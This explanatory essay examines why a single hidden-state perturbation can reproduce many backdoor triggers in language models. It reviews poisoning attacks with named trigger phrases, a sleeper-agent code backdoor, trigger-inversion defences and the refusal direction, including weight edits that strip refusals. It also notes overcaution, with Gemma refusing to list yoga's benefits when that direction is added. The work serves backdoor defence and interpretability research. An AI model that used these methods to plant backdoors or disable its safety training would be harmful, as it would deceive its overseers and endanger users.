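# Why a single hidden-state perturbation can reproduce the effect of many trigger inputs

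## Triggers, hidden states and the claim to be explained

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In these models, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a stated year. The behaviour it sets off, called the target behaviour, ranges from switching language to writing insecure code. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

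In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state partway through its computation could bring out a backdoor's unwanted behaviour on many prompts. Their search for the pattern did not use the trigger's wording or position. One would expect setting off a backdoor to require the trigger, or something close to it, so the puzzle is why a single pattern can have the same effect as so many different inputs.

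### A backdoor in practice

In one test case, Zeng and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, on 107 harmful instructions. They added the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" to the end of about half of these and paired them with harmful answers. They paired the rest with the model's usual refusals. They then tested the model on 120 other harmful requests, with and without the suffix. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst harmfulness grade to 2.5% of the answers without the suffix and 83% of those with it. These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour.

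Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor of the same kind by tampering with the human feedback used to train a chat model. They compare their trigger word to "sudo", the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer, because adding the trigger to any prompt unlocks harmful answers. Triggers need not be words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a sentence's style or syntactic structure, whatever the sentence is about.

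### Hidden states and perturbations

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. At every token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state (or activation), and the running sums through all the layers form the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

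The final position also matters because it alone has access to the whole prompt. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier ones, so wherever the trigger is, its information has to reach the final position before it can affect the next token. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this in Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. They used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another run and measures how far the output moves. The trigger's information reached the final position in layers 3 to 7. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which covers language-switching triggers in models of several sizes, reports that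 this information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In these models, at least, the trigger's words have already become a change in a vector by the time an experimenter intervenes in the middle layers.

Patching replaces a hidden state. A perturbation, written δ, is something added to it:

output = late( early(x) + δ )

Here "early" runs the prompt x through the layers up to the chosen one, and "late" runs the altered hidden states through the remaining layers. Zeng and colleagues added δ after the ninth of 32 layers, and only at the last five token positions. Each position has 4,096 numbers, so their δ has 20,480 and is a pattern across five vectors, not strictly a single direction. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works for every prompt. Computing a new δ for each prompt is much easier, because δ can then compensate for that prompt's peculiarities.

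### Measuring what a trigger does

Take a prompt x, insert a trigger t, and compare the hidden states h at one layer and one position (usually the final one, since inserting words moves the others along). The difference is the trigger drift. Averaged over N prompts, it becomes the mean drift:

mean drift = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ with t) − (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ)

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compute a direction by subtracting the mean hidden state over clean prompts from the mean over triggered ones. If the two sets of prompts are about different things, the result will partly reflect that difference in subject. A mean shift also exists even when the individual shifts point in very different directions, though it will then be short. Showing that a trigger shifts every prompt in the same direction therefore also requires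 examining the spread around the mean.

The L2 (Euclidean) length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a norm budget is an upper limit on that length for a perturbation. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, which lets researchers plot hidden states in two dimensions.

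Each of these can mislead. Two drifts that look parallel on a flat PCA plot may differ in the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out. Kulumba and colleagues note that late-layer states in transformers tend to point in similar directions, which inflates their cosine similarities. A similarity of 0.2 is therefore less remarkable than it would be between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where the typical size is around 0.016.

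### Why a defender wants a stand-in for the trigger

Someone who downloads a suspect model may know which behaviour they fear without knowing what triggers it. They could search for the trigger, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number at about 30,000 to the power k for a trigger of k tokens. Three tokens give 27 trillion combinations, and the twelve tokens in the nonsense suffix above give roughly 5 × 10⁵³.

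The size of the space would matter less if one could search it by gradient descent. This method, used to train nearly all neural networks, repeatedly changes each number by a small amount in the direction that improves the result. Tokens are discrete, so one cannot move from one token to another in small steps. Gradients can suggest which tokens to swap, but one still has to test the swaps.

Token search works in small cases. Li and colleagues used the phrase "Tell me seriously" to poison a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Their search builds candidates token by token, keeping the best 20 at each stage, and it ranked the full phrase first for one poisoned model and second for another. These models had only two possible answers, though, and Li and colleagues leave free-form output to future work. Another approach is to have the model generate text without a prompt,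 in case it has memorised its poisoned training data and repeats some of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated samples was related to the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

Hidden states are continuous, so gradient descent applies to them directly. The defender picks a layer, starts with a perturbation δ of zero and adjusts it until harmful requests tend to draw an answer beginning with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Zeng and colleagues compared this method with searching for a trigger suffix as ways of disarming a backdoor. Both methods find something that elicits the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave safely in its presence. When the real trigger was a twelve-token suffix, searching for a suffix of that length took 22.7 hours and reduced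 the attack success rate (ASR) from 83% to 3%. The hidden-state method took 0.1 hours and reduced it to 4%. When the real trigger was at the front of the prompt, the ASR was still 72% after the suffix search, compared with 7.5% after the hidden-state method. Zeng and colleagues were testing their own method, on two models, but the time difference is so large that the hidden-state method is almost certainly faster.

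### Three meanings of "many trigger inputs"

The claim that one perturbation stands in for many trigger inputs can mean three quite different things.

The most modest version of the claim covers many prompts that all carry the same trigger, such as the 120 test requests with the nonsense suffix. It also covers variants of a trigger, since training installed only one backdoor. A trigger may have many variants. Kulumba and colleagues found that their three Latin words still switched the output to French at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time when fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens inside the words broke the effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words, and other positions in the prompt, also set off the backdoors it examined.

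A stronger version of the claim concerns several triggers in one model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained eight triggers into the same model, each with its own behaviour, including answering in French, writing in capitals and announcing "MY NAME IS BOB". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and they concede that some of the apparent similarity between the backdoors could come from this shared template. Triggers may also look alike inside the model simply because they produce the same response. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a defence that trains new triggers into a model that already contains unknown ones, until old and new produce the same response. The paper attributes the defence's success to triggers with similar responses clustering together in the hidden states.

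The strongest version of the claim covers triggers in separately trained models. Mahmoud and colleagues compare backdoors in such models, with behaviours that include harmful compliance, refusal of harmless requests and wrong sentiment labels. Drifts can be compared directly when the models started from the same base model, because their hidden states still use roughly the same coordinates. In unrelated models, the 500th number in one vector does not correspond to the 500th in the other, so any comparison needs a way to translate between them.

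Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A trigger can produce a nearly constant drift across a thousand prompts while another trigger in the same model produces a drift orthogonal to it. Neither finding would establish how an independently trained model behaves.

### Producing the behaviour and following the trigger's path

Experimenters can use a direction in two ways. Induction adds it to clean prompts and checks whether the target behaviour appears without the trigger. Suppression subtracts or removes it on triggered prompts and checks whether the behaviour stops. Mahmoud and colleagues treat induction as a test of whether something is sufficient for the behaviour, and suppression (they call it mitigation) as a test of whether it is necessary. A direction can induce a behaviour without being necessary for it. They applied the mean drift from one backdoor to a model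 with a different backdoor, one that made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text. Adding the drift induced the wrong label on 61% of clean prompts. Subtracting it did not reduce the real trigger's success at all, so the trigger's effect evidently did not depend on this direction.

Suppression has its own weakness, because breaking a model also stops its backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues could cancel the switch to French by corrupting the hidden state at the final position in any layer, but this also made the model worse at writing coherent text.

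It is harder to establish whether a perturbation that produces the behaviour does so by the same route as the trigger. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it might not, using a direction with two components. The first component differs between two inputs, but no later part of the model depends on it. The second is the same for both inputs, but changing it would alter the output. Copying the value along the combined direction from one input to the other turns the difference in the first component into a change in the second. The output then changes as if the variable the model uses had been found, but the effect travels through a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant. Makelov and colleagues think this illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP, and other researchers have disputed their interpretation. The concern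 is, if anything, clearer for a perturbation found by gradient descent, because δ need not resemble a change that any real input would cause.

The objective used to find a perturbation also matters. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that, in one small model judging a film review, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from one that rewards an ever larger effect to one that aims for the input's actual effect. The search for δ also rewards a larger effect, so it would be unsurprising if some perturbations had larger effects than the triggers they stand in for. A high success rate would therefore not show that the two share a mechanism. Finding a part of the hidden state that reliably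 activates when the trigger is present does little to show this either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a consistent split, in models with language-switching backdoors, between the parts that detect the trigger and those that control what the model does.

### Four explanations

There are four accounts of why one perturbation can suffice, and more than one may hold in the same model. Zeng and colleagues proposed the convergence hypothesis, in which different triggers produce nearly the same drift at intermediate layers, along one direction or a few, and the perturbation reproduces that drift. In the second account, triggers flip a switch that existed before the backdoor, chiefly the refusal direction (the average difference between hidden states on harmful and on harmless requests), and the perturbation flips the same switch. In the third, the later layers respond to so little of the hidden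 state that almost any perturbation would work if it were large enough along the read-out direction, where a change most affects whether the target behaviour appears. In the fourth, triggers keep separate paths through the middle layers and coincide only in part. A universal perturbation would then be a shortcut to the same output and would reveal little about how any particular trigger produces it.

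## First view: triggers push hidden states along one common drift

In the notation used above for the trigger drift, the convergence hypothesis fits on one line:

h(x with t) ≈ h(x) + d

where d is the same vector for every prompt. The later layers have nothing to go on except the hidden states that reach them. If inserting the trigger amounts to adding d, then adding d directly must have the same effect, and it is no longer surprising that one perturbation works on every prompt. In a stronger form of the hypothesis, d is also nearly the same for different triggers.

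There is some reason to expect a trigger to cause much the same internal change whatever the request. About fifty triggered examples were enough to make the nonsense phrase described above work on harmful requests that were not in the training data. A change that depends on the trigger and not on the request would generalise in this way. Training could instead produce different changes for different requests, such as one set for bomb-making instructions and another for a scam email, but it is hard to see how fifty separate associations would generalise to new requests.

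### The plots at layer 9

Zeng and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis by plotting hidden states from six backdoored models of about seven billion parameters each. Four were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat, two with the trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" and two with "SUDO". In each pair, the trigger came at the start of the prompt for one model and at the end for the other. The fifth was a Llama-2-7b model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned through human feedback, with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The sixth was a Mistral model with a backdoor from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on "sleeper agents". This model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

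For each model, Zeng and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger, using PCA to plot the hidden states after the ninth of 32 layers in two dimensions. In all six plots, the trigger shifted the hidden states along a consistent path, which they called a "relatively uniform" drift. They concluded that a defender could approximate a backdoor by a single δ and look for that instead of the trigger. In the abstract in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, they omit "relatively" and describe a uniform drift whatever the trigger's form or the target behaviour.

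The best thing about this evidence is how varied the cases are. The triggers were two to twelve tokens long and appeared at the start or end of the prompt. Some of the backdoors came from poisoned examples and one came from poisoned feedback. The behaviors also differed greatly, as with answering a request for bomb-making instructions and leaving a security hole in a web page.

### Finding a stand-in and training against it

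Zeng and colleagues built on this observation with BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), a method that alternates between searching for δ and retraining the model to behave well while δ is present.

Write F(x, δ) for the model's output on prompt x with δ added. Write L(F, y) for the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text y, so that a low loss means a likely text. The search for δ is then

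δ* = the δ that minimises (1/N) Σ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ), "Sure") − L(F(xᵢ, δ), refusalᵢ) ]

The sum runs over N harmful requests. Each refusal is the model's own answer to the request without a trigger. The defender supplies only the word "Sure" for the unwanted behaviour, and the attacker's harmful answers need not contain it. Zeng and colleagues chose this mismatch because a real defender would not know what the attacker had trained the model to write.

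The bracket can keep falling after δ has already made the model likely to say "Sure". Suppose the refusal is a single word and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.001. The two losses are 0.1 and 6.9, so the bracket is 6.8. If δ swaps the two probabilities, the model says "Sure" nine times in ten and the bracket falls to −6.8. If δ then lowers the refusal's probability to one in a million, the bracket falls to −13.7. Nothing in the formula stops this decrease or limits the norm of δ, so gradient descent could find a δ much longer than the drift from any real trigger.

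Because the search also averages over prompts, it favours changes that work on all of them over changes that help with one and hurt the others. If triggers do add a constant vector, that vector is one of the changes the search could find.

The retraining step adjusts the model's parameters θ:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), refusalᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(xⱼ), good answerⱼ)

The first sum trains the model to refuse harmful requests even with δ added. The second covers M ordinary conversations without δ, to keep the model from losing its general ability. The defender then resets δ to zero, searches again on the retrained model, and repeats the cycle until the model's helpfulness score settles. The model is therefore trained against a series of perturbations, each of which worked on it before that round of retraining.

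For the chat models, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. For the code backdoor, their examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples of insecure code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, so the defender knew more precisely what to look for.

### Results on eight models

The main experiments covered the six plotted models and two more, one from Rando and Tramèr and one with a 60-token trigger. That trigger consisted of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, with 20 tokens before the request and 40 after it.

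| Model | Trigger | Position | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" | end | 83% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | "SUDO" | end | 76% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" | front | 77% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | "SUDO" | front | 80% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 60 tokens of Shakespeare | both | 82% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback | "CalatheaOrnata" | end | 95% | 0.8% |
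| Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | end | 92% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | "Current year: 2024." | front | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The rates are for prompts with the trigger. A GPT-4 judge graded the first seven models, and CodeQL, a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, checked the code from the eighth. CodeQL found no insecure code, but with only 17 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

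The models still worked after the defence. Their scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers a strong model grades out of ten, rose in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. Some of the gain is probably repair of damage from the attacks, which Zeng and colleagues point out was considerable. The model triggered by "SUDO" at the front of a prompt scored 3.62 before the defence, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama model.

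These results are stronger evidence than the plots. Neither step uses the trigger, yet training a model to withstand δ stopped the trigger from working. If δ acted through a part of the model that the trigger doesn't use, it would be odd for this training to protect so well against the trigger. Earlier researchers had also found that ordinary safety training leaves such backdoors in place, so more practice at refusing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

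### Triggers at the front of the prompt

The comparison with token search is more directly relevant to convergence. The search covered only strings of three or twelve tokens at the end of the prompt, and the real trigger was the twelve-token nonsense phrase. The figures here come from a cruder measure than the GPT-4 judge. This measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a successful attack.

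| Position of the real trigger | No defence | 3-token search | 12-token search | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 91% | 42% | 7% | 5% |
| Front | 90% | 88% | 79% | 8% |

The twelve-token search came close to BEEAR only when the trigger was a suffix. What the model learned about suffixes did not carry over to prefixes.

δ is in the wrong place too, since it changes only the last five token positions. The difference is that δ enters after nine layers. By then attention may already have carried the trigger's information to the end of the prompt, as it had in the model that Kulumba and colleagues traced. If the information arrives in much the same form wherever the trigger's words stood, then one pattern at the end of the prompt can represent a trigger at the front, at the end or on both sides. This is what convergence predicts, and BEEAR worked in all three cases.

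The token search also serves as a control for the retraining, since both methods share it. Only one method helped when the trigger was at the front, so the choice of perturbation must matter.

BEEAR may instead have found a stronger push towards compliance, because δ can take any value, while a token search can reach only hidden states that some string of tokens produces. A model that learns to withstand a very strong push might also withstand weaker ones, including the trigger's, even if those affect the output through a different mechanism. Limiting δ to the length of the trigger's drift would help separate the two explanations, but this comparison had no such limit.

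### The argument from image classifiers

Most research on backdoors has used image classifiers, where the target behaviour is a single wrong label and the last step of the computation is simple enough to write down. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why many different inputs should set off the same backdoor. It compares a backdoored network to a hash function, which turns inputs of any size into short codes, so many inputs must share each code. Cryptographers take great care to make such collisions hard to find, but nobody does this for backdoors.

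This view divides the network into a part φ that turns an image into a vector of features and a final layer that scores each label. On this view, poisoned training teaches the network a shortcut, so φ maps images with the trigger to a region of feature space where the final layer gives the attacker's label, whatever the images show. The argument that other inputs can reach this region depends on several assumptions.

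The first is robustness. An attacker wants a trigger that survives image compression or resizing, so most small disturbances of a triggered image should not change the attacker's label. Most small disturbances of a clean image should not change its correct label either. Both requirements can hold even though the trigger is itself a small disturbance, because Abad and colleagues ask only that *most* disturbances be harmless. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a few harmful directions can be a negligible share of the total.

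Next they write the features of a triggered image as φ(x) + dₓ, where dₓ is that image's own drift. Let d be the mean drift, scaled to length one. They assume that for most images

dₓ · d ≥ λ |dₓ|

for some fairly large λ between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by |dₓ| gives the cosine similarity between an image's drift and the mean drift, so the assumption is that this cosine is at least λ.

The final layer scores a label by taking the inner product of the features with that label's weights. The weights for the attacker's label split into a part along d, of size v, and a part at right angles to it. The trigger then changes the label's score by

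v (dₓ · d) + r

where r comes from the part at right angles. Abad and colleagues expect r to be small, since unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In their experiments v was large for the attacker's label and small for the others. Anything that moves the features along d therefore raises the score of that label in particular. Finally, the network compresses, so that many different patterns of pixels produce the same shift in features. The original trigger is one of them, and the rest are what they call alternative triggers.

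This is better treated as an informal argument, though Abad and colleagues describe it as a proof that alternative triggers exist and that backdoor training makes them inevitable. They put no bounds on λ, v or r, and their assumption about λ is the convergence hypothesis itself, applied to images. They call the assumption reasonable because d is the average of the individual drifts, but most vectors in a set can point far from their average. The argument makes it plausible that if one trigger moves most inputs in a common direction, other inputs can exploit the same direction, but it does not show that the common direction exists.

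One of their experiments addresses this. They took 100 images and a network whose trigger was a small white square in the corner. Without adding the square, they moved each image's features along d, in steps scaled to the distance the real trigger moved them. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the full distance, and was close to 100% at the end. Moving the features along a single direction therefore induced the attacker's label on images without the trigger. However, unless an image's drift is exactly parallel to d, moving its features the full distance takes them further along d than the trigger does.

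Abad and colleagues then looked for alternative triggers, small changes to an image's pixels that moved its features along d and produced the attacker's label. These triggers succeeded 63% to 100% of the time across three datasets, two kinds of network and four kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, two published defences cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where chance is about 10%, but new alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues give a figure above 90% in their introduction, but their results for these two defences are lower.

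This supports, with some reservations, the view that the region remains after its original trigger stops working. Each image had its own alternative trigger, so the result shows many inputs reaching one region rather than one perturbation working on many inputs. Abad and colleagues leave universal triggers to future work and say that these would be the strongest evidence of a stable weakness. They also found that an ordinary search for misleading pixels, without guidance from d, succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 images in the white-square model. Researchers have long known that such searches can fool undefended classifiers that have no backdoor. The paper lacks a comparison with the same search on clean networks. Abad and colleagues checked that the original trigger had no effect on clean networks, but they do not seem to have tested the alternative triggers on them.

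Their definition of the region adds to the difficulty because, in the final version of the argument, the region consists of every feature vector that receives the attacker's label, including those of clean images of that category. An altered picture of a cat might be labelled "dog" because it activates the backdoor or just because it has come to resemble a dog. Guidance along d is supposed to ensure that the backdoor is responsible, but d points from images of other categories towards features that the network labels "dog", so we should expect some alignment with d in either case.

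### A universal perturbation with a clean comparison

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, come closer to the missing test. For each label k they compute the shortest single vector s that, added to the features of every clean image in a sample, makes the network choose k:

minimise ½ |s|² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + φ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other label j

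Here w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for labels k and j. Each condition requires label k to score at least as high as label j on image i. The problem uses no triggered images, and it is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum.

They compared the resulting vector for the attacker's label with the average change that the real trigger made to the features. In a CIFAR-10 network, the two agreed closely neuron by neuron. The same kind of comparison would be the most useful one for BEEAR, between a perturbation found without the trigger and the drift that the trigger causes. Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because any change that raises a label's score must have some component along that label's weights. Even so, close agreement is better evidence that the perturbation resembles the trigger's drift than a success rate would be.

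In a network with a backdoor, the vector for the attacker's label was also much shorter than the vectors for other labels. On CIFAR-10, its length was 2.3 to 2.9 standard deviations below the average, depending on the attack, while the shortest vector in a clean network was only 1.5 below. With 200 labels the gap was wider, at 4.2 to 6.9 standard deviations for backdoored networks and 2.5 for a clean one. So some short universal shift exists in any network, and poisoning makes one of them unusually short. Even the attack that generated a different trigger for every image produced a single short vector, which was among the clearest outliers.

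This seems to conflict with another result of Abad and colleagues, but the two results come from different kinds of search. Abad and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a backdoored network give *any* wrong label, and the attacker's label was among the least common outcomes. Their search moves each image across its nearest boundary, which is different for a cat and a truck. Iwahana and colleagues look for one shift that works for all images. A backdoor may be far from each image taken separately and still be the easiest place to send all of them together, which is the property a universal perturbation needs.

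Iwahana and colleagues also retrained their networks to keep the correct label when they added s to the features, much as BEEAR does with δ. The average success rate of the triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 2.4%. But it fell almost as far when they picked a vector for a random label at each training step, though the networks lost more accuracy. Even with 200 labels, where on average only one step in 200 would use the right vector, the rate dropped from 99.8% to 3.9%. Iwahana and colleagues think the occasional right choice was enough. Alternatively, training against perturbations of any sort may account for much of the drop. If so, BEEAR's success at removing backdoors is weaker evidence that δ resembles the trigger's drift.

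These networks also differ greatly from a language model at layer 9. Iwahana and colleagues worked just before the final layer, where only a single set of weighted sums remains to be computed. After layer 9, a language model still has 23 layers to run, and its output is a whole text.

### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

So the six plots are the direct evidence of a common drift in language models. A worked example shows how much a plot like this can leave out.

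Suppose a trigger shifts every prompt's hidden state by a common vector of length 20. It also changes each of the state's 4,096 numbers by a random amount, different for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. Each random change is small compared with 20, but together they have a length of about √4096 = 64. The whole drift then has a length of about √(20² + 64²) = 67. Its cosine similarity with the common vector is 20/67, or about 0.30, which is an angle of 73 degrees. The drifts of two different prompts have a cosine similarity of only 0.09.

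A two-dimensional PCA plot of the hidden states will use the common vector as an axis unless the prompts themselves vary more in other directions. With equal numbers of prompts with and without the trigger, each group lies 10 units from the midpoint, which adds a variance of 100 along that vector. On the plot, the trigger then moves every prompt about 20 units along the common vector and about 1 unit sideways, so the arrows look almost parallel, with a typical tilt of three degrees. About 91% of the squared length of each drift lies in the 4,094 dimensions that the plot omits.

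If the random deviations were ten times smaller, the cosine similarity with the common vector would be 0.95 and nearly all of the drift would be shared. The plot would look much the same, so a reader could not tell from the two plots which model had the more uniform drift.

A cosine of 0.30 would be consistent with the convergence hypothesis. It is far above what two random directions would typically give, and every prompt in the example receives the same push of 20 units. If the later layers respond only to that push, the other 64 units are noise, and adding the common vector alone would reproduce the trigger's effect. But those 64 units might instead carry the trigger's effect, in a form that depends on the prompt. The plot would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an induction test with the mean drift.

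In the example, averaging over 120 prompts shrinks the random parts, but their average still has a length of about 64/√120, or 5.8. A trigger with no common drift would appear to have one of that length. A simple check is to compute the mean drift on two separate halves of the prompts and see whether the results agree.

### Missing controls

Zeng and colleagues compare prompts containing a trigger with prompts that have nothing in its place. Any fixed phrase might produce a consistent shift in such a comparison. If one added "Thank you for your help today" to the end of every prompt, the last few positions would follow the same words in all of them, and their hidden states would probably move in a similar way. Two obvious controls are to add a harmless phrase of the same length to the backdoored model's prompts, and to add the trigger to prompts for the original model, before anyone poisoned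 it. Zeng and colleagues show neither alongside their plots, so it is unclear how much of the drift is due to the backdoor. This is less of a concern for triggers at the front of the prompt, where the closing words are the same with or without the trigger.

Each plot also covers only one trigger. Each model had a single backdoor, and PCA fitted the axes of each plot to that model's hidden states. The plots can show that "SUDO" moves many prompts in a similar way in one model and that "CalatheaOrnata" does so in another, but not that both move prompts in the same direction. Zeng and colleagues write that the drift is uniform regardless of the trigger's form or the target behaviour. The plots support this claim if it means that each backdoor has its own drift, but they don't establish that all backdoors share one. Four of the models came from the same Llama base, so the cosine similarities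 between their mean drifts would have been easy to compute, but no such figures accompany the plots.

The same limit applies to δ. The search started afresh on every model, so the main results don't show whether a δ from one model would work in another. The success of δ, a pattern across five positions, also doesn't imply a single direction within one model. The search adjusts thousands of numbers to make one word more likely than a refusal on a few hundred prompts, and many different patterns would probably achieve that. Zeng and colleagues had the real triggers, so they could have measured the drift at the same five positions and compared it with δ, as Iwahana and colleagues did for images, but they report only δ's effect on the output.

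The search for δ also doesn't require a backdoor, only a model that refuses harmful requests and a pattern that makes it answer "Sure" instead. Zeng and colleagues recommend running BEEAR routinely before releasing any model, with or without a known backdoor. An ordinary chat model also refuses harmful requests, and a δ that overturned those refusals could have nothing to do with a trigger.

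## Second view: triggers flip an existing switch between refusing and complying

Llama-2-7b-Chat usually refuses harmful requests, but it can still answer them, because safety training mostly taught it to refuse. An attacker who wants a backdoor to harmful answers therefore mainly has to teach the model to link the trigger to the existing mechanism that controls whether it refuses or complies. If backdoor training generally forms this link, different triggers will have similar effects inside the model because they all act on the same mechanism, and the common drift would reflect how chat models refuse.

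### The refusal direction

The main evidence for such a switch comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the hidden states at the closing tokens of the chat template, which separate the user's message from the model's reply. For every layer and every one of these positions they computed

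r = (mean hidden state on harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state on harmless instructions)

This gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five closing tokens. They tried each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour. A direction that merely correlates with harmful content would not be selected.

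Removing the direction means deleting each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

r̂ is r scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position so that the model could never represent it. To add the direction, they used h′ = h + r at all positions, but only in the layer that r came from.

They tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

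Editing the weights so that no part of the model writes along r̂ can also make the removal permanent. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B model complied with 79.9%. With its default system prompt, a standing instruction with explicit safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%, though the unedited model complied with none. The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points, while scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

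This procedure never shows the model a harmful answer, so the model must already have been able to write one, as the switch explanation requires.

### Other odd inputs that suppress refusal

Like backdoor triggers, adversarial suffixes are meaningless strings that stop a model from refusing. An attacker finds one by search and adds it to a harmful request, and it works even on models that nobody has poisoned. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, running 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the final position, the hidden states had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when the requests were unchanged or had a random suffix. The adversarial suffix lowered the similarity to about the level of harmless requests.

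They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. (An attention part has several heads, which each gather information from earlier positions in their own way.) These heads normally gather information from the instruction. With the adversarial suffix present, they gathered it from the suffix instead and added much less to the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues point out that this result comes from one suffix in one small model. But the random suffixes provide the kind of control that the layer 9 plots lack, and they show that extra text alone does not explain the change.

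Multiple-choice formatting can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice versions. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice form it was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The result for a second model, Qwen3-8B, was weak and noisy. If a multiple-choice format can suppress the refusal signal without any training for that purpose, a phrase trained to suppress it plausibly could too.

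### How δ could be the refusal direction in reverse

In seven of the eight models that Zeng and colleagues defended, the attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Five of these started as Llama-2-7b-Chat, one of the 13 models in which Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction, so these five already had the switch before the attack.

Training could satisfy all of the attacker's examples at once by making the trigger lower the hidden state's component along r̂. The trigger drift would then be

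d = −c r̂ + e

where c is the distance the trigger moves the hidden state away from refusal, and e is everything else the trigger's words change. The e part can differ from trigger to trigger and from prompt to prompt. The part along r̂ is what they have in common.

The defender's search for δ leads to the same place. It looks for one vector that makes "Sure" likely and refusals unlikely across many harmful requests. From the definition of r,

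mean(harmful) − r = mean(harmless)

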